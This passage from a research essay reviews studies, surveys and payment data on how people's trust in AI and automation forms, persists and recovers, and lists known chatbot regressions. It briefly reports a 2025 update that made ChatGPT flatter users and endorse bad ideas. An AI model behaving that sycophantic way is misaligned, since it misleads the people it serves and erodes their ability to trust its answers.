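The simplest way to correct an impression would be to tell people how accurate the system is. Ahn and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which Yin and colleagues found that both stated and observed accuracy affected people's trust. Pareek and colleagues, citing the same experiment, stress that observed accuracy affected trust regardless of the stated figure. A published score can therefore influence someone who hasn't used the system yet, but it is unlikely to outweigh a bad experience with it.

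People who have seen little of a system are easier to influence, as Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025) found in *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*. Forty-two students did a mock job interview and later read feedback that they believed came from an AI, but researchers had scored every interview by hand using the same method. Before seeing the feedback, half the students read that the AI was a "basic" model built by a graduate student from 150 interview transcripts, and the other half read that it was an "advanced" model from Meta trained on 63 million news articles.

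Students who read the advanced description agreed more with the feedback and were more willing to apply it in future interviews. When they re-scored answers they had already scored themselves, they moved further towards the system's score. These effects were moderate, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.44. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, though with 21 students in each, a moderate difference could have gone undetected. A free user may therefore think less of an answer from a chatbot labelled "mini" than of the same answer from one labelled "Pro".

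Explaining how a system reaches its answers helps less than many designers have hoped. Some of Ahn and colleagues' participants saw a bar chart of the factors that most influenced the AI's answers, either in general or for that particular couple. The charts did not improve people's predictions. They raised reliance by roughly 0.1 standard deviations, but whether this effect appeared depended on how the researchers analysed the data.

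Nourani, Roy and colleagues, in *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, tested whether explanations could undo the effect of seeing an AI tool's strengths or weaknesses first. Participants used a tool that searched cooking videos to check whether cooks had followed kitchen rules, either with or without explanations. Those who saw its strengths first relied on it too much and made more errors. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors because they checked more themselves, but they underestimated what the tool could do. According to Chu and colleagues, this research also showed that explanations can make users overconfident about how well they understand a system. Explanations show how the tool reached an answer, but users need to know whether the answer was right to correct their opinion of the tool.

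### Announcing an update

The pictures experiment mainly tested what an AI can say to win back trust. The AI labelled ten pictures with 80% accuracy, ten with 20% and ten more with 80%. Between the second and third sets, some participants read a message in which the AI apologised, denied that the mistakes were its fault, promised to do better, or said that the model behind its judgments had been updated. A control group saw no message. Participants who read the update message then waited six seconds, which made the update seem more real.

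Participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale after each set. The drop in accuracy lowered trust by 0.74 points among people judging shapes and 0.70 among those judging animals. With no message, trust recovered only partly when accuracy returned to 80%. The table shows the difference in trust from the control group after the last set, calculated from the comparisons that Pareek and colleagues report.

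| Message | Shapes | Animals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |

Only the update message led to significantly more trust than no message. The increase was about as large as the drop in trust when the AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The effect was almost the same size in both tasks, which had different participants, so it is unlikely to be a fluke, although each group had only 30 people.

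One participant wrote, "I assumed the updated model would produce more accurate judgements". Others said that the update made them less suspicious that the AI had been giving wrong answers on purpose. The promise also offered improvement, but several people doubted that a machine could promise anything. An update gives people an explanation for the errors and a reason to think they are over. Someone who heard nothing had seen an AI go from good to bad and back to good, and had no grounds for ruling out another bad spell, so it was reasonable for her trust to recover only partially.

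Forgiving a period of poor performance after a credible update is also reasonable. But people who read the update message ended with more trust than they had after the first set, when the AI had been exactly as accurate. Nothing they saw supported that increase. They took the announcement as evidence that the system was better than any they had used, giving it much more weight than a careful observer would have.

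Participants who had formed a higher opinion of the AI in the first set still trusted it more in the third, even among people with equal trust after the second. This doesn't show that the first ten pictures influenced trust more than the next twenty, because everyone had seen an AI with the same accuracy in the first set. The difference was between people, some of whom trust machines more readily than others.

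Accuracy rose in every group after the message, so the experiment did not test the case that matters most for deployed chatbots, in which an update is announced but the system is still inaccurate. A fair test would vary the message and the improvement independently. It would also measure whether people followed the AI's labels as well as how much they trusted it, because the experiment compared the messages only on trust ratings. If the message raised reliance by the same amount whether or not the system improved, it would be no use as a remedy for outdated beliefs, because it would also lead people to rely too much on systems that were still inaccurate.

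Some evidence suggests that real performance would still affect trust. Several participants said they trusted the updated AI because it also seemed to do better, and earlier researchers who simulated model updates found that people who knew the subject adjusted their trust as the model's answers changed. The danger is greatest for people who can't check the AI's answers, who were also the most easily misled when Jones and colleagues withheld feedback.

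OpenAI's mistaken cut to GPT-5.2 Thinking's "Extended" setting in January 2026 is a real example of the missing case. A chat notice saying "this model has been updated" would have been true, but if users had reacted like the people who judged shapes and animals, it would have led them to trust the model more during the weeks when it was thinking less.

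## Studies that follow the same users over days, months or years

Most participants in the experiments with automated aids and chatbots formed an impression and gave their last opinion on the same day. Someone who tried ChatGPT in the spring and hears about a new model in the autumn has had months to forget the details, read about other people's failures or get used to working without it. Researchers have to study the same people more than once to find out how their impressions change over time.

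Researchers who track the same users over time have mostly studied driver-assistance systems, though they have also studied a safety system in fighter jets over several years. In nearly all of this work the system stayed much the same while its users got to know it, so the studies can show how quickly an opinion settles but not what happens to a settled opinion when the system changes. The exception is an experiment with a house-hunting website, in which researchers made the site's advice better or worse from one session to the next.

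### Eight orders of good and bad advice

Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression*, recruited people online for three sessions, two days apart. Each session had two tasks, and in each task participants could earn a £0.25 bonus by finding the one house out of 12 that met a fictional tenant's three or five requirements. They could click through the listings themselves or press a button for the system's suggestion, which they could submit at once or check first. The system's suggestions were either right in both tasks of a session or wrong in both.

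The 201 people who finished were in eight groups of 24 to 26, one for each possible order of good and bad sessions. They filled in a trust questionnaire after every session, scored from 1 to 7. Tolmeijer and colleagues compared the groups on average trust over the three sessions:

- People who had three good sessions trusted the system more than any group that had two.
- Among people with two good sessions, the order made no detectable difference.
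- Among people with one good session, those who had it first trusted the system more than those who had it last (p = 0.013). Those who had it in the middle did not differ detectably from either.
- Of these three groups, only the one with the good session first trusted the system more than people who never got good advice.

Tolmeijer and colleagues concluded that first impressions are highly influential and that later recovery is "futile" for a system that misses its first chance. But in their group that had a bad session followed by two good ones, trust rose after the second session and again after the third.

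The main comparison also has the same flaw as the summed trust ratings in Desai and colleagues' robot experiment, because a good first session can raise all three ratings, while a good last session can raise only one. Suppose everyone starts with a trust rating of 4 and, after each session, moves halfway towards 6 if the advice was good or halfway towards 2 if it was bad.

| Order of sessions | Trust after 1 | Trust after 2 | Trust after 3 | Average |
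| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good, bad, bad | 5.00 | 3.50 | 2.75 | 3.75 |
| Bad, good, bad | 3.00 | 4.50 | 3.25 | 3.58 |
| Bad, bad, good | 3.00 | 2.50 | 4.25 | 3.25 |

These imaginary people give the latest session the most weight, the opposite of clinging to a first impression. Those whose good session came last end up trusting the system most, but those whose good session came first have the highest average trust, as in the experiment. The average is therefore not enough to distinguish a lasting first impression from an opinion that follows recent events.

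The same rule predicts an equally large gap of half a point between good–good–bad and bad–good–good. Tolmeijer and colleagues found no significant difference there and suggested that being right most of the time might outweigh first impressions. But with about 25 people in a group, a gap of the same size can easily be significant in one comparison and not in another.

### Who pressed the button again

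The records of what people did allow a better test, because participants decided whether to ask for a suggestion at the start of the third session, before they had seen any of that session's advice. Groups whose first two sessions were the same can therefore be combined.

| First session | Second session | People | Asked for a suggestion next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | Bad | 48 | 48% |
| Good | Bad | 50 | 58% |
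| Bad | Good | 52 | 65% |
| Good | Good | 51 | 75% |

A good second session raised the share who asked by about 17 percentage points, and a good first session by about 9. The more recent session seems to have mattered more, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. Chance also explains part of each effect. On the first task, before anyone had seen a suggestion, people who would have a good first session were already 5 points ahead of the rest, as were people who would have a good second one. The two groups in the first row had the same experience, yet 33% of one asked for a suggestion compared with 63% of the other.

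Whether people used a suggestion, however, depended more on early advice than on late advice, by the order-effect test. In third-session tasks where the advice was good, people who asked for a suggestion pressed the button to submit it 85% of the time if their first session had been good and 66% if it had been bad. The quality of the second session made almost no difference (75% and 76%). Among people who had had one good session and one bad, the figure was 82% if the good one came first and 63% if it came second.

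This is the experiment's best evidence of a lasting first impression, but it is modest. The last comparison is based on 63 suggestions, many of them in pairs from the same person. People who didn't press the button may also have looked up the suggested house and chosen it by hand, since participants picked the right house in 92% of all third-session tasks. If so, a bad first session led them to check the advice more, which took a little extra time but lost them no money.

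Of the people who asked for help after two bad sessions and got their first good suggestion, two-thirds submitted it directly. Participants probably regained trust so fast because they could compare every suggestion with the tenant's requirements, unlike the people in the Dalhousie colour task, whose trust mostly failed to rise as the aid improved.

Tolmeijer and colleagues left 26 people out of the trust analysis because they had never asked for a suggestion, so their answers about the system's performance meant nothing. The rule is sensible, but it removes a non-random 13% of the sample. Because these people never saw any advice, whatever kept them from asking must have come from outside the experiment. Some may simply have liked searching. Others may already have had a low opinion of such systems, like people who have dismissed chatbots because of what they have heard, and they saw nothing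 in the experiment that could change it.

Some people who did try the system seem to be missing from the analysis too. Leaving out 26 of the 201 participants gives 175, but the degrees of freedom in the main trust test fit only 154. The other 21 may have skipped the system in one or two sessions and so had no valid trust score for those sessions. In that case, the analysis left out people who tried the system and gave up on it, the behaviour that produces the hot stove effect, and the recovery in trust was seen only among those who kept using it.

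### Cruise control with three descriptions

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and slows it to hold a distance from the car in front. Its sensors can't handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to take over. In a doctoral dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, the psychologist Matthias Beggiato reports an experiment in which 51 people each received one of three descriptions of such a system. One was correct, one left out the problems that would occur, and one warned of additional problems that never happened. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks, using an identical system.

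With experience, all three groups' understanding of the system moved towards that of the correctly informed group. Trust, however, grew steadily only among people who had read the correct description or the excessive warnings, though it started lower in the latter group. Among those who had read the flattering description, trust fell from drive to drive and did not recover.

The over-warned drivers are the closest match to someone with an outdated low opinion of AI. A teacher who heard in 2024 that chatbots invent their sources, and who now uses one that seldom does, was also warned about a problem she will rarely meet. If she is like the drivers, her trust will start low and rise with use, and the effect of the warning will fade.

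More surprisingly, the high opinion did the lasting damage. Drivers who expected a flawless system learned the same facts as the others but trusted it less and less. Similarly, people who saw the face detector improve did not trust it more. Perhaps the drivers judged the car against the description, or perhaps they stopped believing whoever wrote it.

High opinions outlasted low ones in this study, the opposite of what the hot stove effect predicts. This is probably because all the participants drove with the system again, whatever they thought of it.

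Beggiato measured attention as well as trust by giving drivers a secondary visual task, which they should do less of when they expect trouble. Drivers given the correct description cut back as difficult stretches approached. Those given a description that made the system sound better than it was did so only after it had failed unexpectedly once. Drivers who had been warned too much had already relaxed by the second drive.

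A second study, *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015), had 15 drivers who were new to adaptive cruise control (ACC) read the owner's manual and then drive the same route on real roads ten times in two months. Trust followed the power law of learning, changing a lot over the first few drives and less and less after that. It levelled off after the fifth drive, by which time each person had driven 185 km in about three and a half hours. A later review, *Trust in automated vehicles*, notes that trust rose most steeply after the first drive and never fell substantially.

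So an opinion of a system can settle within an afternoon's worth of use. The study doesn't show how hard a settled opinion is to change, because nothing about the car changed after the fifth drive. Related work has the same limitation. In *Designer Driving*, by Kazi, Stanton and colleagues, 15 people drove a simulator over ten days with a cruise control that worked always, half the time or never, but each driver had the same version throughout.

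In both of Beggiato's studies, drivers also tended to forget limitations they had read about but not experienced. Forgetting a warning can help if it is false or out of date, but it is harmful if the warning is true. Someone who reads that a chatbot makes mistakes in tax law, then asks it only for recipes, may have forgotten the warning by the time she has a tax question.

### What happens between sessions

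Breaks between uses could strengthen or weaken an impression. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, June 2026) reports two studies that measured trust before and after each break. Across the two studies, 45 people each made five 25-minute drives through a city in a simulated car that steered and braked by itself, over 9 to 13 days. They had to watch the road and take over if necessary.

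Trust rose slightly during the first four drives and fell slightly in the one or two days between them. The drops got smaller over time, and people began the fourth and fifth drives with clearly more trust than they had at the start of the first. The researchers had no comparable group whose first drive went badly, so they couldn't see whether new distrust fades in the same way.

In the first study, with 22 people, the car drove without any fault until the last session. In the second, with 23 others, it also handed control back to the driver five times in each drive, with four seconds' warning. Average trust was 3.54 in the first study and 3.21 in the second, and Nkusi and colleagues conclude that meeting a system's limits helps calibrate trust. That is plausible, but these results support it only weakly, because the gap in trust between the two groups was already there before the first drive,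 and they took part in separate studies months apart, without random assignment.

Near the end of the fifth drive, the car failed to brake for a construction barrier and gave no warning. Of the 22 people who had seen only faultless driving, 19 intervened only after passing the speed limit sign where the failure first became visible. Two of the 22 hit the barrier. The earlier drives had led them to trust the car too much, just as a good record had led the students to accept an AI assistant's first wrong answer.

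Behaviour may keep changing after stated trust has settled, which may take as little as three and a half hours. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* followed 29 people through four weeks with a system that steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead. In the third and fourth weeks, drivers using it were more likely to be distracted or to have both hands off the wheel than when they drove manually, though the pattern differed between the three groups. Their habits were apparently still shifting after two weeks.

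*Long-term One-year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving* had a much longer gap. In a simulator, 28 people took two automated drives and came back a year later for two more, using a lever to report their discomfort throughout. The correlations between the two years were high, from 0.62 to 0.82, but they show only that the people who were most uneasy the first time tended to be the most uneasy a year later. Everyone could have become much calmer without changing the correlations. Initial trust was the most important of the personal factors linked to discomfort, which again points to differences between people as well as to impressions of the system.

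### Fighter pilots and a system that rarely acts

Laboratory participants are usually novices, and *Understanding Is Key*, a study of automation in real operations, points out that some aspects of trust may take longer to develop than an experiment lasts. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) lets researchers follow trust over several years among people whose lives depend on their judgement. When an F-16 is about to hit the ground, for instance because the pilot has blacked out, the system briefly takes over the controls and flies the aircraft clear.

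Joseph Lyons, a psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, said in Wright-Patterson AFB's *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust* that pilots initially did not really like Auto-GCAS, which takes full control of their aircraft. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides by military researchers, lists the long delay in adopting Auto-GCAS as one of two cases in which distrust of automation led to deaths.

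The Air Force fielded the system in September 2014, and Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed pilots from 2015 to 2018. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises three years of results. The activation rate is presumably the share of pilots who had experienced the system taking over.

| Year | Surveyed | Interviewed | Trust | Activation rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
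| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

Trust in cruise control settled within hours, while trust in Auto-GCAS took more than two years to reach its final level. This is probably because users see cruise control working whenever it is on, whereas Auto-GCAS acts only in an emergency, so most pilots were judging it without having seen it work. If the amount of evidence matters more than the time that passes, a programmer who works with a chatbot all day could revise an old opinion in a week, while someone who opens it once a month could need years.

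Pilots got much of their evidence second-hand, as stories of aircraft the system had saved spread through the squadrons. Lyons describes a video of one save, involving a student pilot, as the tipping point. By the third year it was "kind of legendary". Word of mouth can evidently repair a bad reputation as well as spread it, as long as the evidence is vivid and people believe it, which is more likely with a video of a pilot being saved than with a company's announcement.

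The system had also made errors early on, which caused uncertainty but didn't ruin its reputation. Lyons says the effect of the errors depended on how pilots explained them and whether they had technical information. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports that pilots interviewed in the first year blamed faults on hardware problems, and lists this among the factors that shaped their trust. Faulty hardware can be replaced, so this fits the idea from the firefighter experiments that a bad experience lasts longest when people explain it by something permanent about the system. The interviews can't prove that idea, because pilots who already liked the system may have been more willing to excuse its faults.

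The figures could have risen for reasons other than pilots changing their minds. The number of pilots surveyed fell by almost half between the first year and the third, and the yearly totals don't show how many took part more than once. By the third year the Air Force had built the system into its training, so newer pilots had never flown the F-16 without it and had no earlier opinion to revise. Engineers were also using the survey results to improve the system, and a fix for unnecessary activations was on its way. The study therefore shows that the overall opinion of a fleet's pilots can go from doubtful to very favourable in about three years, but it doesn't show how many individual doubters changed their minds.

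### People who leave

People in a long-term study may leave it, or stay in it but stop using the system. Either can make trust appear to recover when it hasn't. If 60 people rate a chatbot at 50 out of 100 and another 40 rate it at 20, the average is 38. If those 40 leave, the average rises to 50, although nobody has changed their mind.

In the house-hunting experiment, 54 of the 255 people who started were missing from the final results, nearly all because they had not come back. Dropout doesn't seem to have depended much on the quality of the advice. Those who remained included 101 people whose first session was good and 100 whose first session was bad, so if the groups started out equal, about as many people left after a good start as after a bad one. But Tolmeijer and colleagues paid everyone an hourly wage and added £1 for each return visit. Ordinary chatbot users aren't paid to return,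 so these return rates are weak evidence of whether they would come back after a bad first session.

Participants in the driving studies had even less opportunity to quit. Nkusi and colleagues paid participants €75 at the end and told them to keep the automation switched on as much as possible. They lost only three of their first 30 participants to missed appointments, but lost five more to technical problems. Beggiato's simulator drivers were also there to use the cruise control.

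Paying participants to keep using a system limits what these studies can show about low opinions in particular. If bad impressions last mainly because people stop using the system, the payment removes the cause. The studies can show what happens to a bad impression once a person is using the system again, and their evidence on this is fairly consistent. Low opinions faded within a few sessions when people could see how well the system was doing, though a little extra checking may have remained. The studies do not show how many people would have gone back on their own.

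The house-hunting experiment comes closest to measuring this, because participants could come back for later sessions without using the system again. In the group that always got bad advice, the share asking for a suggestion fell from 54% on the first task to 29% on the sixth. In the groups that had two bad sessions, about half still asked at the start of the third. Asking took one click on a page they already had open. Trying a chatbot again may mean finding a task for it, learning what has changed or paying for a subscription, so fewer people would probably go back.

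Researchers could reduce the problem by tracking everyone who started using the system, and counting those who gave up as non-users instead of dropping them from the analysis. Trust is harder to measure, because people who have stopped using a system have no recent experience to rate. They can still predict how often it would now succeed at a given task, and researchers can check the prediction.

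Researchers could also compare newcomers with people who have really quit. After the system improves, they would find people who had given up on it and pay a randomly chosen half to use it for a week alongside new users. The unpaid half would show how many people go back on their own.

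## Surveys and usage records from deployed AI systems

Researchers paid most of the people in the long-running studies to keep using the system. Surveys and payment records also cover people who stopped or never started, so they are well suited to testing Karpathy's claim that much of the public judges AI by old or free models. But none of the surveys below records both when people formed their opinion and which version they based it on, so they can't distinguish outdated beliefs from differences in experience or values.

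### Half of adults, and the ones who stopped

In March, Ipsos (2026) asked 2,021 American adults, in a poll for the research group Epoch AI, "Which of the following AI services have you used in the past week?" Of the respondents, 31% had used ChatGPT, 21% Google's Gemini and 3% Claude, while 49% had used none. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults conducted a month earlier, found that 49% use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily.

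The two halves are not quite the same people. Of those who told Ipsos they had used Gemini, 47% had seen an AI summary above ordinary Google results. Pew counted these summaries separately from chatbots. People who encounter AI mainly through search summaries have recent evidence of what AI can do, but only from a system they didn't choose.

It is hard to tell from either survey how many people tried a chatbot and gave up, and Pew made it harder in 2026. Until then, Pew asked people whether they had "ever used" a chatbot, so someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and then stopped counted as a user. The 2026 figures divide adults into those who ever use chatbots and those who do not, which groups that person with people who have never tried one.

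Two polls allow a crude estimate of how many people have tried a chatbot and stopped. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, reanalysed an August 2025 poll of 2,301 adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research and reported that 42% had never used a chatbot. That share can only have fallen since. If 51% of adults were non-users in February 2026, then at least 9% of adults, or more than one in six non-users, had tried a chatbot and stopped. The polls used different wording and samples, so the estimate could easily be several points off.

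For *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026), Pew Research Center asked non-users whether each of five possible reasons was a major reason, a minor reason or not a reason they don't use chatbots.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major | Minor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not interested in using them | 60% | 23% |
| Concerned about personal information | 54% | 24% |
| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 30% |
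| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Think others will judge them for it | 3% | 11% |

Non-users who named accuracy as a major reason for not using chatbots make up about 23% of all adults (45% of 51%). An outdated belief about accuracy could therefore be a major reason for staying away for at most 23% of adults. The true number must be lower, because some of these people have never used a chatbot, and some would reasonably distrust today's systems just as much after trying them, since every current model still makes mistakes.

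Two-thirds of non-users thought it unlikely that they would use a chatbot in the next 12 months, and only 5% thought it very or extremely likely. Under the retesting rule, those who have no tasks for a chatbot are right not to try one.

### What people think chatbots can do

The questionnaire in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) comes closest to testing whether first impressions of AI capability persist after the models change. The researchers asked whether people pay for a generative AI tool, how often they had used one in the past 30 days, and whether they had had good or bad experiences. They also asked, "Overall, do you have a positive or negative opinion of Generative AI's capabilities?" A separate question covered AI's impact, so a person could call the technology both powerful and harmful. But the researchers did not ask when the bad experience happened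 or with which system. A follow-up question would have let them check whether people with old bad experiences rate AI lower than people with recent ones.

Most survey answers about AI accuracy are too vague to go out of date. In May 2025, 70% of the 1,503 Americans surveyed for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, which is still true. To find an outdated belief, pollsters would need to ask for a number, such as how many of 20 given questions a chatbot would get right, and then test a chatbot on those questions.

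Some common misconceptions about AI don't come from older models. In Mishra's analysis, 45% of people thought a chatbot answers by looking up the exact answer in a database, and only 28% knew that it predicts which words should come next. Regular users did no better, at 44% and 27%. No chatbot ever worked by looking up exact answers in a database, although the belief is a little closer to the truth now that many of them search the web. People who believe this are more likely to overtrust a chatbot than to underrate it. About half the public didn't know that AI makes things up. Slightly more non-users than users knew this (52% to 49%), but the gap is small enough to be chance.

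The public doesn't seem to think that AI has stalled. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, 63% said too quickly and 2% too slowly. The question assumes that AI is advancing, so the answers don't identify people who think it isn't. Someone can also believe that AI in general is moving too fast and that the chatbot on their phone is useless.

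Opinions of AI can also worsen as the systems improve. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares Swiss surveys from early 2022 and the summer of 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release, and reports that acceptance fell over those 17 months. Acceptance is about whether people want AI to be used, and some may want it less because it works well.

Panels, which question the same people repeatedly, would be better evidence. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) describes one in which employees of a state transportation department rated Microsoft's Copilot on usefulness, ease of use, trust and their intention to use it, before they had access and again in the eighth week. Because the first answers were about a tool they expected to use and the second about one they had used, the researchers adjusted the wording and treated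 the two sets as parallel, not identical. This design can show how expectations change with experience. To detect outdated beliefs, the researchers would have to continue the panel through a change of model and keep questioning employees who had stopped using Copilot.

Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) began a monthly tracker in October 2026 that repeats the same core questions. It can follow the population closely, but its figures aren't strictly comparable with Epoch AI's March and July polls, which worded their questions differently.

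Experimental evidence gives reason to be careful with survey answers about AI capability. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports on 162 people who did three tasks with a GPT or Claude model. They saw a page listing the model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, but the model they used was sometimes stronger or weaker than described. According to the paper's full title, users' evaluations reflected their expectations more than the model's performance. So someone who recently used a strong model may still answer a survey based on how that model was described.

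People are also poor judges of their own AI use. In the experiments in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use AI to think of another word for "enjoy", but 54% of those given the task used it.

### How far free models trail paid ones

Few Americans pay for AI. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, used card records covering 174 million consumers and found that 2.9% were paying for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI products in April 2026. Nearly all had plans costing $30 a month or less. The records leave out free accounts and subscriptions that employers buy. In the Ipsos poll, 4% said they paid for ChatGPT themselves, 3% said they had a paid subscription through an employer or school, and 85% said they had none.

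Of the people who told Ipsos that they used AI for work, 33% used a service their employer provided, and 50% used their own subscription or no subscription. Epoch AI reports from its own polling that people with employer-paid subscriptions are far more likely to use AI for work than free users, with people who pay for themselves in between. This could be because paid subscriptions offer better models, or because employers buy subscriptions for staff who have a use for them.

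Many users don't know which model they have. Ipsos asked people who had used AI in the past week how often they were "switched to a less capable or slower version of the AI". Fifty-seven percent answered never, 18% said it happened at least once or twice a month, and 25% weren't sure.

How outdated free users' impressions of AI are depends partly on how far free models lag behind paid ones. In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company HyperWrite, wrote in a widely shared essay that the free version was more than a year behind what paying users had. He thought most people were judging AI by an obsolete product. Fast Company's *In defense of not paying for AI* (2026) called the claim "provably false" and told readers they could learn a lot about the state of AI without paying.

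If models are compared by release date, Fast Company has the better case for ordinary text chat, because OpenAI's pages for May and October 2026 show that free users were at most one generation behind subscribers. Voice mode, Karpathy's example, was the exception. But only 15% of the recent AI users in the Ipsos poll had ever had a voice conversation with an AI service, so more people probably saw voice mode fail in video clips than while using it.

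Shumer's argument is stronger if the gap is in what people have seen AI do. A free user who asks for recipes and letters can judge fairly well how chatbots handle those tasks, but she can't learn from this whether an AI agent could work on a program for an hour unaided. Only 9% of the recent users in the Ipsos poll, or fewer than one adult in 20, had ever used an AI system that completed tasks autonomously. Most people have no evidence about agents, not even outdated evidence, so any opinion they hold must come from other people or from their experience of chat.

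### Who comes back after a new release

Egan and colleagues found that 20% to 45% of an AI provider's customers were still paying after a year. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费* (2026), 77% of OpenAI's new subscribers were still paying after one month and about 45% after a year, compared with nearly 70% after a year for Netflix and Spotify.

People who leave one AI provider may still use AI. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, quotes the attorney Jonathan Gropper, who says that advanced users carry several subscriptions and move between them. Egan and colleagues found that paying for more than one service is common, though less so as the models have improved, and that people care much more about having some AI service than about which one. People who cancel may also keep using the free version, but card records don't show free use.

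In a month when OpenAI or Anthropic released a stronger model, the share of users who switched to it from a rival or resubscribed was about 25% higher than in an ordinary month, or about 125 people for every 100 who would otherwise have done so. In the following month it was 23% higher. This is the best available evidence that users respond to improvement, and the response looks modest. The figure combines returning customers with people who were paying a competitor and were presumably following the news, and it doesn't show what share of all lapsed users came back.

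App-store records are consistent with this. A study of seven AI assistants from 2023 to 2025, summarised by the University of Maryland's Smith School, found that the whole category tended to grow around major launches, with little sign that one assistant grew at the expense of others. This growth could have come from newcomers or from people trying assistants again.

Other payment data are more positive. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* reports that PNC Bank found subscriptions "getting stickier", with about 2% of households paying, up roughly 155% in a year. Michigan Public (2026), citing the Bank of America Institute, puts the share at about 3% in February, up 10% in a year. The growth figures are too far apart to reconcile without knowing how each bank counted. The two accounts of loyalty needn't conflict, since retention can improve and still be low.

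Evidence about why people cut back is thinner. *Rise of the AI refuseniks* (Nield, 2026) reports a survey by the publisher Future in which the reasons included privacy and over-dependence. TechRadar attached the survey's 31% figure to two different claims, one about people choosing human interaction over AI and the other about a fall in heavy daily use, so the figure is too ambiguous to use. Privacy was also near the top of the list for Pew's non-users. Neither reason reflects a low opinion of what AI can do, and neither would go away if the models improved. But nobody seems to have asked lapsed users whether a particular failure put them off, and when.

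### The capability gap

OpenAI uses the term "capability gap" for the difference between what its models can do and what people do with them. There is disagreement about whether light users are missing something or, as Evans suggests, have little need for ChatGPT.

In the Ipsos data, 34% of people who had used AI in the past week had used it on only one day, and 62% had done no more than one or two quick tasks on their busiest day. Of the employed users, 74% said there was no part of their job that AI now did for them. People might use AI this lightly because they underrate a powerful tool, or because they have correctly found it to be of little use to them.

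The accounts differ on what should happen when free users get a better model. Their use of AI should grow if they were held back by not having seen what it can do, but barely change if they have little need for it. OpenAI may be running something like this test. In the passage that Willison quotes, Evans describes the company's advertising business as partly a way to give non-paying users its newest and most expensive models, in the hope that they will use ChatGPT more. OpenAI could compare free users' activity in the weeks before and after each change to the free default model, but outsiders can't see those records.

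Even a clear rise wouldn't show that outdated beliefs had been the obstacle, because a better model is also more useful to people whose beliefs were accurate. A sharper test would look at tasks that a user tried once, saw fail and never tried again. Researchers could show half of these users the current model doing the task with the users' own material. If they then keep using it for the task while the others don't, an outdated belief was holding them back. If they see it succeed and still don't use it, Evans is right about them.

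### How long regressions last

People who keep using a system that has got worse can notice the decline, and records of known regressions give some idea of how soon they do.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse bad ideas. Users posted examples within days, and the company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. OpenAI said afterwards that its own tests had looked good and that trial users had tended to like the new version, though some expert testers had felt that something was off. Users can therefore like a new version at first even when it is worse than the one it replaced.

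According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), users began reporting worse answers from Claude in early August 2025, but the company found the reports hard to distinguish from ordinary complaints and started investigating only in late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent. It found three separate bugs. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, these sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code in some answers, and made the system select lower-quality responses too often. Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) dates two of the bugs, one of which affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 for almost a month.

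The table puts these next to the 2026 regressions described earlier.

| What went wrong | Start | Reversed or fixed | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o flatters users | 25 April 2025 | 28 April (rollback begins) | 3 |
| Bug affecting Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Bug affecting Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 | 26 August 2025 | 5 September | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking's "Extended" setting thinks less | 10 January 2026 | 4 February | 25 |
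| Claude Code's default reasoning effort lowered | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code keeps losing its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Claude Code told to write less | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The flattery was easy to see in almost any conversation, and OpenAI dealt with it in days. Faults that affected a minority of requests, or made answers somewhat worse instead of absurd, tended to last for weeks. (By the time Anthropic told Claude Code to write less, it had been looking into complaints for over a month, which may be why that mistake was so short.)

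In both Anthropic episodes, the users who complained were right, and the company's own checks were slower to detect the problems. In 2025, those users did not necessarily know what had caused the change. Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and attributed the problems to the bugs alone.

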